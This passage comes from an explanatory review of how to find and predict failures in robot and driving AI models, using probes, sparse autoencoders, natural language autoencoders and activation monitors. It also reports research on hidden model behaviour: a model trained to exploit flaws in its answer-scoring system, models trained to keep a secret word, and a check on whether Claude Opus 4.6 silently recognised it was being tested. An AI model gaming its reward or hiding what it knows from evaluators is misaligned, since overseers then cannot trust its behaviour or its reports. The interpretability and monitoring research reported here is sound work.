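An engineer who knows what to look for can train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Probes by Lu and colleagues read object positions and other states from the VLA model OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy at most layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026). But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody thought to label, which is a serious gap when compiling a list of hazards.

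A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it on a large collection of recorded activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few learned directions. *Llama Scope* (2024), which applied SAEs to a language model, gives the plain version. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

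x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b to minimise a loss with two terms,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F),

where F is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, and λ sets how much. Designers also have to fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise, training could shrink every strength, lengthen every column to match, and avoid the penalty.

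Suppose the three directions above are both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, with no offsets and λ = 0.1. For a pedestrian alone, the strengths are (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 0.1. For the pedestrian with the cyclist, the strengths are (0.5, 0.5, 0), half what they should be. The reconstructed vector is therefore half the correct length, which gives a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. The SAE still detects both road users in this scene, where the fixed threshold detected neither.

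The features come without names. Someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one and judge what they have in common.

### Grasping, carrying and memorised scenes

In a study presented at the robotics conference CoRL 2026, Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on π0.5, a VLA with a separate action expert. They recorded π0.5's activations on 1,693 simulated tabletop episodes from the LIBERO dataset and 2,000 real-world episodes from the DROID dataset, including 250 in which the robot failed. At each time step, they averaged the activations over all tokens to get one vector of 2,048 numbers for each layer of the VLM. The SAEs for those layers had 2,048 features. They kept the 100 largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

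The researchers inspected 120 randomly chosen features from the two models and judged 95 (79%) interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity coincided with a recognisable event or visual state. Some features tracked events closely. One LIBERO feature became active at each grasp and placement, twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. A DROID feature produced 16 separate bursts in an episode in which the robot moved eight bottles.

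Far more features were tied to particular training episodes than were general. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised and fitted a classifier to four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature appears, its number of bursts per episode, and the bursts' duration and peak strength. They then applied the classifier to every active feature.

| Model and data | Features in the language-model layers | General | Memorised |
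|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

This suggests that a hazard list could include the robot replaying a memorised movement in a scene that has changed. Swann and colleagues propose a monitor that would warn users when a robot relies on memorised features. They also cite tests in which models' success rates fell from above 90% to nearly zero after systematic changes to the tasks.

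The percentages are approximate. The people who labelled the 30 features consulted the same kinds of statistics that the classifier uses, and they left out ambiguous cases, so the classifier's near-perfect score on those features is weak evidence of its accuracy on the thousands of others. The classifier can also label a general feature as memorised if the event the feature responds to is rare in the data. Swann and colleagues recommend comparing datasets rather than relying on the absolute figures, but that comparison is also imperfect because LIBERO and DROID each had their own classifier.

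The averaging also matters for safety. An input with three camera images has 768 image tokens, so a person who covers twenty of them contributes less than 3% of the average. SAEs on averaged activations may therefore be poor at finding a small object at the edge of the picture, even if they are good at finding the phases of a grasp. Swann and colleagues also tried separate vectors for each image and each word, and found the results promising but generally harder to interpret.

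### What a dictionary of features leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that one can convert an activation to features and back without loss only if the reconstruction error is zero. The part left over can contain anything. Rare features are especially likely to end up there, and hazards are often rare. Suppose a feature of strength 1 occurs in one activation out of 100,000. Ignoring it adds 1 to the squared error on that activation but only 0.00001 on average, so training puts very little pressure on the SAE to learn it.

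The sparsity penalty also distorts the features that the SAE learns. Suppose that the model has one direction for "person" and another, at right angles to it, for "carrying an umbrella", which only applies to people. Representing a person with an umbrella takes two separate features at strength 1, with a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature with a direction halfway between the two can represent the same combination at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined direction, and the "person" feature stays at zero whenever the person has an umbrella. Researchers call this absorption. If an engineer used the "person" feature to detect pedestrians, it would look reliable in dry weather but miss people carrying umbrellas in the rain.

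In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A feature for people, for example, might split into people by day and people at dusk. Neither version is the correct one, so the number of "parts" depends on the SAE width that the researcher chose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Advice on width also differs. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that wide SAEs helped to give each unit a single meaning. Swann and colleagues kept theirs narrow because, on their smaller robot datasets, wider ones had many more features that never became active.

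SAEs have also done poorly against simpler tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate a language model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Giving the agent an SAE did not reliably improve its success rate in any configuration, but when the agent could search the model's pretraining documents, it often found the explanation almost immediately. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents with an SAE succeeded only if it had been trained on the documents that described those flaws. An SAE may therefore be least useful when an investigator doesn't already have the relevant data.

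Defenders of SAEs can answer some of these criticisms. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs from different random initializations and found that the leading features of an episode kept reappearing, which makes them less likely to be artifacts of the SAE. Pach and colleagues based their measure of single meaning on a large user study, so the improvement they report doesn't rest only on their own impressions. Ko argues that, for counting a failure's backups, SAE features come closer than neurons to being one component each. Despite their negative result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an SAE applies a simple operation to the activation and presumably has less scope than a language model to make things up. An SAE also takes little enough compute to run on far more text.

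Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also describes SAEs that work on averages over a whole turn of conversation, so people have fewer activations to read. These replies make a reasonable case for using SAEs to notice things, but the list of features is still incomplete, and an FMEA needs a complete one.

### Borrowing another model's concepts

An engineer can also choose the concepts first and use a second model to look for them. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. CLIP is a vision-language model (VLM) that produces vectors instead of text, and it is trained to place the vectors for an image and its caption close together. They wanted to debug ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes, such as truck, cat and frog. Its encoder turns a picture into 512 numbers, and its head turns those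 numbers into a label.

Hu and colleagues ran the same images through ResNet18 and CLIP and fitted a matrix M and an offset d that convert ResNet18's vector z into CLIP's format, Mz + d. For each of 18 concepts, such as "metallic" and "ears", they averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions about it. For a picture of a truck, the converted vector should lie closer to "metallic" than to "ears". They recorded the share of truck pictures that pass each such comparison in a grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. Subtracting the grid for misclassified trucks from the grid for correctly classified ones shows which concepts ResNet18 encoded wrongly in the misclassified pictures.

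The same conversion helps to locate the fault. When ResNet18 mislabels an image of a truck that CLIP labels correctly, CLIP can be used to classify ResNet18's converted vector. If the result is still "truck", the encoder probably represented the image correctly and the error occurred in the head. If the result is something else, the error is more likely to be in the encoder. By this test, about 60% of ordinary misclassifications were head errors and 40% were encoder errors. For adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier, about 90% were encoder errors. Comparing a new image's grid with the stored ones also detected both kinds of problem while the classifier was running, with roughly 80% accuracy.

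This comes close to telling an investigator whether the car that drove on towards a pedestrian did so because the encoder missed the person or because the planner failed to act. But the answer depends on the conversion, Mz + d. If it fits unusual pictures badly, it will map a sound vector to the wrong place, and the encoder will be wrongly blamed. The heatmaps rely on the same conversion, so they aren't an independent check. The test also requires CLIP to recognise the object, which excludes pictures that are hard for both models. When the encoder and the head are both wrong, Hu and colleagues count only the encoder error, since repairing the encoder would mean updating the head anyway.

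### Activations turned into prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, without needing a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one word's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation from it. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.

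The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights directly to reduce the error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. For the publicly released NLAs, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and made the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Starting from untrained copies produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This initial training accounts for at least some of the descriptions' resemblance to a report of somebody's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

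They score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstruction scores 0 if it always guesses the mean activation and 1 if it is perfect. Scores reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction from the prose still misses 30% of the variance.

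Anthropic used NLAs in 2026 to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This made the researchers suspect a defect in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This is close to a complete fault attribution, although the evidence for the fault came from the data rather than the NLA descriptions.

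They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is in a test, so they checked whether the NLA's readings changed when they should. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had written nothing about being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they rewrote, although some differences were within the noise. The readings are therefore useful for comparing situations, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

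Some evidence suggests that NLAs extract information that the model cannot easily report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

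### Catching an NLA's inventions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use several checks:

- They compare each claim with the input text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations.
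- They run the NLA on neighbouring tokens. Claims that recur are more likely to be true.
- They delete one claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims does more damage on average, but the result is too noisy to settle any single claim.
- They look for support from another method, such as SAE features.

All but the last were tested on claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. There is no comparable way to check a claim about the model, such as "the model suspects a trick", and these are the claims investigators most want to trust.

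In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) think the problem lies in the score itself, because a good reconstruction proves that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes it correctly. "Third shelf, fifth from the left" is enough to find a book in a library but tells a reader nothing about its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their objective doesn't require a description's meaning to relate to the activation. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but a plain English sentence can still identify an activation while describing it falsely.

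Longer training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that confabulation grew during training in three families of open models. They slowed the growth by having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. Bazzani and Mossing had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this for a short final stage of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

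The amount of text an NLA must generate also limits its use. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining one activation per token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating around five million tokens.

The template lens, or T-lens, is much simpler. Its template for the word "perhaps" is the average of the activations just before "perhaps" appears in a large body of text. The score measures how strongly a new activation resembles that average. A high score for "perhaps" on a sentence that sounds certain might indicate unexpressed doubt. It might also mean only that "perhaps" would fit grammatically at that point, so the score needs to be compared with scores on similar sentences. Anthropic used the T-lens alongside NLAs to investigate real security incidents in 2026. Because NLAs can confabulate and the T-lens only scores single words, the investigators regarded agreement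 between the two as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept.

### Present, but perhaps unused

Two driving models could have identical weights up to layer 20 but differ in their later layers, so that one turns the "pedestrian" direction into braking and the other cancels it. Given the same camera images, both compute the same activations at layer 20. A probe, SAE, T-lens or NLA applied there cannot distinguish the two models, even though only one car brakes. Observing an activation can show that information is present, but not that the model used it.

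Ko uses the toy robot whose braking is always blocked to illustrate the difference between what a representation encodes and what the model does with it. A probe shows that the person is correctly encoded, but it doesn't explain the collision. In Swann and colleagues' experiments, pushing π0.5 along a feature's direction sometimes had the expected effect, such as making the arm hover above an object, but many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable influence on the robot. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which judges NLA descriptions claim by claim, defines a faithful claim as one that is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes what the model computes next.

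Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA description can show what caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A language model then had to judge this from the NLA description alone. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

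Saying that information is "present" in an activation may not mean much, since a pedestrian is also present in the camera's pixels, where a good enough classifier could find them. The more powerful the tool that reads an activation, the more it may be inferring itself. This is a reason to prefer simple probes and to be cautious with NLAs, whose verbalizer is a full language model that can make its own inferences.

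Finding nothing is even weaker evidence. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic NLA on layer 24, then ran it on six models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. An investigator who looked only at layer 24 might have concluded that the word was not there.

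## Finding and predicting failures from recorded runs

Developers who have recordings of a model failing can start by studying the failures and examine the activations later. Companies that operate robots or cars collect such recordings anyway. Developers can use them to add entries to a hazard list and, if the recordings include activations, to train a monitor that warns of the next failure.

### Sorting failures into types

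An analyst would struggle to sort a hundred thousand crash videos by hand. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used AI models to sort failures into types without giving them a list of types. For each failure, their software starts at the frame where it happened and works outward in both directions, keeping a frame only if its CLIP vector differs enough from that of the last frame kept. A VLM then writes a likely cause based on these frames, and a language model groups the written causes into types. The groups depend on how the prompt is worded, so the language model repeats the grouping with several wordings and merges the results.

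Gupta and colleagues tested this on RoboFail, a collection of kitchen-robot failures that experts had sorted into eight types. A language model scored how well the automatic types matched the experts' types, and all eight were covered. The explanations of single failures were less reliable. A language model rated 76% as agreeing with the experts on simulated videos and 57% on videos of a real robot. The method can still find a type when many explanations are wrong, because it needs only enough correct ones to form a group. Someone investigating a single accident has only one explanation to work from, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a wrong one can sound plausible.

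They also sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The resulting types, such as rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and poor visibility, were close to a list that the US Department of Transportation uses. People were driving all of these cars, because no public collection of self-driving failures was available, so the videos could not show a car braking for a phantom pedestrian caused by quantisation.

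The best evidence that such types are useful comes from a robot in a simulated office. Its collisions fell into types such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 more training samples around such features, and the share of runs that failed dropped from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the environment reduced it only to 34%. The types evidently helped in choosing where to collect data, though the descriptions may be wrong about why the robot hit the walls.

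A list of failure types can also help during operation. When Gupta and colleagues gave theirs to a VLM that monitored dashcam videos for signs of danger, the VLM's F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 54% to 71%. The warnings came about 0.6 seconds in advance.

### Searching a simulator for crashes

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that had not happened yet. They worked with the company Torc Robotics to test a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulator, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at each moment the software adds an error to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance.

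The truck did not crash in any of the 2,000 runs with errors drawn at random. This is limited evidence of safety, because a truck that crashed in 1 of every 1,000 such manoeuvres would still have about a one in seven chance of completing 2,000 runs without crashing.

Two search methods did find crashes. In adaptive stress testing, a second program is trained by reinforcement learning to pick errors that cause a collision, and earns a higher reward for more probable errors. It crashed the truck in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes tended to be similar. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a network to generate whole sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the network on those. It crashed the truck in only nine of 300 runs, but with more varied and much more probable errors. In five of the nine, braking could still have prevented the collision,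 so Warner and colleagues attribute those to the planner. Neither result is an accident rate, because both methods select errors to cause crashes.

### Eigenfailures

Warner and colleagues summarised 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing with principal component analysis (PCA). Each crash becomes a row of numbers, the position errors at successive moments. PCA subtracts the average row μ and finds the direction v₁ along which the rows differ most, then a second direction v₂ at right angles to it, and so on. Any row x is then approximately

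x ≈ μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_k v_k,

where a few scores z replace the many original numbers.

Suppose three crashes have sideways errors of (0.5, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 3) metres at two moments. The average is (1, 2), and the crashes differ from it only along the direction v₁ = (0.45, 0.89). One score, the signed distance from the average along v₁, therefore describes each crash completely. The three scores are −1.12, 0 and 1.12.

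The real crashes formed three clusters. Warner and colleagues converted each cluster back into a sequence of errors, which they call an eigenfailure. Replaying the eigenfailures caused collisions in every scenario they tried, which is good evidence that the patterns capture something that makes this planner crash. But the patterns are far from a full summary, since the first three directions account for only about 40% of the variation in errors along the road.

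The analysis is less suited to showing which errors mattered. PCA measures how the crashes differ from one another, so an error necessary for every crash ends up in μ and hardly affects the directions. Because errors along the road vary more than sideways ones, Warner and colleagues infer that they influence the outcome more. But they also report that a leftward error was necessary for these crashes. The eigenfailures also contain an earlier rightward error, which was unnecessary and came from how the search is rewarded. Finding which errors a crash depends on would require removing them one at a time and rerunning the simulation.

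The search could also find only failures that the simulator could produce. An error can move the other vehicle but cannot make it disappear, so the search could not test what happens when a pedestrian is missed. Warner and colleagues treated the planner as a black box, and their patterns describe its inputs rather than any latent representation inside it.

Deployment logs have a different gap, because failures that cause no harm go unlabelled. For example, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. The hazard is the same as if the pedestrian had stepped into the road, but nobody labels the recording as a failure because nothing happened.

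### Training a monitor on activations

A monitor that reads activations might catch an error like that before it does damage. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for robots, VLA-TuG, which they describe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*.

VLA-TuG first records activations from one layer of the language model inside a VLA, either π0.5 or NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, while the robot works. Each time the VLA plans its next few movements, the software averages the activations separately over the tokens of the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. This gives three vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 6,144 numbers in all. As with SAEs on averaged activations, a small object at the edge of the picture contributes very little to the average.

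To label the runs, Podolinsky and colleagues gave the videos to Gemini, at a cost of about one cent per failed run. For each failure, Gemini marked when the mistake became apparent and chose one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. If there was no single mistake, it marked when a human operator would have taken over. The labels are therefore a model's judgement, and their timing is based on what is visible in the video, so the error in the activations may have arisen well before the marked time.

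The third step is to train the probe. SAFE, an earlier monitor by Gu and colleagues (2025), treats every moment of a failed run as an example of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that this teaches a probe to recognise a robot that has already dropped the cup. From failed runs, they therefore used only the moments up to the failure as examples of failure. They treated every moment of a successful run as normal. Their probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. At every step it gives a failure score between 0 and 1, and a separate output gives a probability for each failure type.

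On 218 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark, other ways of labelling reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. The choice of labelling method mattered much less on a smaller benchmark.

### Setting the alarm

The last step is to choose the threshold score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. SAFE sets its threshold from successful runs alone, so it can limit false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures.

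VLA-TuG limits both. The engineer picks a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β, which is the share of failures where the alarm sounds no later than the failure itself. A procedure called Learn-then-Test then searches for thresholds h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold satisfies

false-alarm rate(h) ≤ α and early-detection rate(h) ≥ β.

Podolinsky and colleagues set δ to 0.1.

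The procedure tests candidate thresholds on runs not used in training. Suppose there are 80 successful runs and α is 20%. A threshold passes only if it causes false alarms in at most 6 of them, or 7.5%. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass by chance about once in 540 trials. Seven false alarms would be too many, because the procedure tests many thresholds and therefore limits the probability of a chance pass to 1 in 400. A similar count on failed runs checks β. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure returns none, and the engineers know they cannot promise those rates.

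The two limits also say something about how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of all runs fail, the proportion of alarms that are genuine is at least

πβ ÷ (πβ + (1 − π)α).

About 58% of runs in the LIBERO-X data fail, so with α at 20% and β at 35%, at least 71% of alarms are genuine. A factory robot would hopefully fail far less often. At a failure rate of 1%, the same formula's lower bound falls below 2%, so nearly all the alarms could be false even though both limits hold.

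### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

To compare monitors, Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the early-detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that raised alarms equally often on failed and successful runs would score at most 20. The figures for SAFE come from their reimplementation of its recurrent version.

| Test | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
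|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG's lead is largest on new skills, such as pressing a button when no training task involved a button. But both monitors' scores drop on unfamiliar tasks by far more than the gap between them. On the real robot, neither scores much above 20, and dating each failure one second later puts SAFE ahead.

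On seen tasks, both limits held in every experiment where the procedure returned a threshold. On unseen tasks, the limits have no mathematical guarantee, because the calibration runs no longer represent the runs to come. Podolinsky and colleagues report that the false-alarm limit still held in up to 86% of cases. That figure is for a limit of 15%, where the procedure returned a threshold in seven of fourteen experiments and the limit held in six of those seven. The engineer was also asking for only 15% of failures to trigger an early alarm. Still, a standard method that always returns a threshold stayed within the same false-alarm limit in only 2 of the 14 experiments, so it seems worthwhile to let the procedure return no threshold.

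Predicting the type of failure was harder. LIBERO-X had seven classes after rare types were merged, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. At its first alarm, VLA-TuG chose the right class for about 35% of failures on seen tasks and 20% to 26% on unseen ones, averaged over the classes. When it could name three classes on unseen tasks, the right one was among them 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the prediction to choose a correction. They show a few cases where pausing the robot and nudging its arm turned a failure into a success, but did not measure how often this works.

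### Failures that look normal inside

Collecting failed runs can be expensive or dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for them by measuring how unusual an activation is. They run the VLA on the data used for its fine-tuning, collect activations just before its final layer, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary separately and together. For a new activation f, the monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

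d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

This measures each deviation relative to its normal spread. If the numbers vary independently, a shift of 0.5 adds 25 to d² where the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.25 where it is 1.

A second detector uses the planned movements alone. The VLA makes a new plan before the robot has finished the last one, so successive plans overlap. Persistent disagreement between them is often a sign of trouble. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either detector's score exceeds its threshold.

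It can miss a failure when both signals look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. If a robot that should fetch the red cup smoothly fetches the blue one, its activations may be familiar and its plans steady throughout. Such failures may be common, since acting on the wrong object was the most frequent failure type in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, at 37%. SAFE and VLA-TuG have a better chance of catching these failures because they learn from failed runs, but they too depend on the VLA's own encoder and can't detect what it doesn't represent.

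### Activations against outputs

An engineer has reason to read a model's activations only if they contain warnings that its outputs do not. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether activations contain such warnings in two driving models. LaneSegNet turns images from seven cameras into a map of nearby lanes, and a frame counts as a failure if the matched lanes are off by more than half a metre on average. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and a plan counts as a failure if it is on average more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took.

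Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor reads | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs and, for VAD, the vehicle's state and command | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

For VAD, the second row uses only 24 numbers: the driving command, the state of the car and the six planned positions. Adding the 512 activations gives no measurable benefit. Under a slightly broader definition of failure that includes collisions, 31% of VAD's plans fail. Discarding the fifth of plans that a monitor rates riskiest lowers this rate to 20.0% if the monitor reads activations, 17.1% if it reads state and outputs, and 17.6% if it reads both.

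The activations predict failure well on their own, but they show no added value beyond what the engineer can already see. A person's height in inches helps to predict their weight, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the height in centimetres. Something similar may happen in VAD, which computes its path from the same activations that the probe reads.

The result depends on the strength of the baseline. On the broader definition of failure, activations scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path with the command and 0.753 for the car's state with the command. Only a monitor that had the planned path, the car's state and the command did better than the activations, at 0.900. Comparing the activations with either weaker baseline alone would have led a researcher to conclude that the activations were the best source.

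Advani and colleagues calculate VAD's failures from its planned path, which could give an advantage to a monitor that uses the path as input. They therefore repeated the comparison with failures that depend on information this monitor does not receive. For touching the edge of the road, the monitor using activations scored 0.780, the one using state and outputs scored 0.818, and the one using both scored 0.802. For passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the activation monitor scored 0.705 and the state-and-output monitor scored 0.703.

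That last case is the closest to the missed pedestrian, and activations ought to help there because the other monitor receives no information about other road users. But in this case Advani and colleagues compared two separate monitors, which by their own standard is a weaker test than adding activations to the baseline.

A monitor may also score well just by using an easy pattern. For errors in the car's heading, a monitor that used only the driving command reached 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor was close to guessing. Measures of how unfamiliar VAD's camera features were did no better, scoring 0.500 and 0.526, although a similar measure scored 0.729 on LaneSegNet. The low scores on VAD are a poor sign for safety designs that rely on a monitor to detect unfamiliar scenes, as HySAFE-AI partly does.

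### How far two models can settle it

Advani and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for driving models in general. They studied two models, neither of which contains a language model. Their probes were small, and a larger one might find something they missed. They also replayed recorded drives, so a bad plan never changed what the car encountered next. Although they found no measurable benefit, there may still be some, since the 95% interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.016 to +0.027 over five repetitions of the training on LaneSegNet.

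The evidence from robots is mixed. On unseen skills in LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG scored 39, while two monitors based mainly on planned movements scored 22 and 14. This result favours activations, but both monitors are weaker baselines than the one for VAD, and nobody tested whether adding activations would improve them.

VLA-FAIL does allow such a comparison, because Seligmann and colleagues report results for its two detectors separately and together. They use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most failures with few false alarms. In twelve comparisons on real robots, adding the activation detector to the movement detector raised this area four times, lowered it five times and left it unchanged three times. But the combination often sounded the alarm earlier.

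It remains open whether monitors for VLAs need activations. An engineer would want a clear gain before using activations, since a monitor that uses only outputs also works on models whose developers do not share their internals.

### Ranking suspects

Software engineers have a method for getting from failed tests to a suspect line of code, called spectrum-based fault localisation. They record which pieces of a program each test executes, then rank the pieces by how much more they feature in failed tests than in passed ones. A well-known formula, Tarantula, gives a piece b the score

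suspiciousness(b) = (F_b ÷ F) ÷ (F_b ÷ F + P_b ÷ P),

where F and P are the numbers of failed and passed tests, and F_b and P_b are the numbers of those that executed b.

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates a fee and contains one wrong number. Two tests fail and three pass. Both failed tests execute the faulty line and no passed test does, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. The condition above it also runs in one passed test, so it scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Any line that every test executes scores 0.5. A programmer who checks the lines from the highest score down finds the bug immediately.

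The method fails when applied directly to a standard transformer. Every run uses every layer and weight, so all layers and weights score 0.5 and the method cannot rank them. It needs elements that occur in some runs but not in others. SAE features might work, although the ranking would omit any feature the SAE never learned.

Kanwal and colleagues instead divided the space around the robot into cubes called voxels, with sides of 0.02 units (presumably two centimetres). A run "executes" every cube that the tip of the arm enters, and the risk of a new run is the rank of the most suspicious cube on its path. They compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts by four VLAs to pick up an object.

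The two best formulas tied at an AUROC of 0.704, and Tarantula reached 0.655, about the same as the best measure of unsteady movement. A measure that also used the object's position did better than all of them, at 0.756. These scores are for complete runs, so they don't show whether the map could give a warning in time. When Kanwal and colleagues applied the maps to a different task, moving one object near another, the two best formulas dropped to 0.572.

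The size of the cubes also affects the ranking. Tarantula was the best formula for three of the four VLAs when the cubes had sides of 0.05, but it performed close to chance when the sides were 0.01. Choosing the cube size, like choosing the width of an SAE, determines what counts as a part, so the researcher's choice changes which parts are flagged as suspicious.

Researchers usually judge fault localisation by how far down the list a programmer has to look before reaching the fault. Kanwal and colleagues could not calculate this because a cube of air can't contain a bug. A suspicious cube may simply be near the objects that are hardest to grasp, but it could help a developer decide which part of a failed run to watch first.

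### From an alarm to a fault

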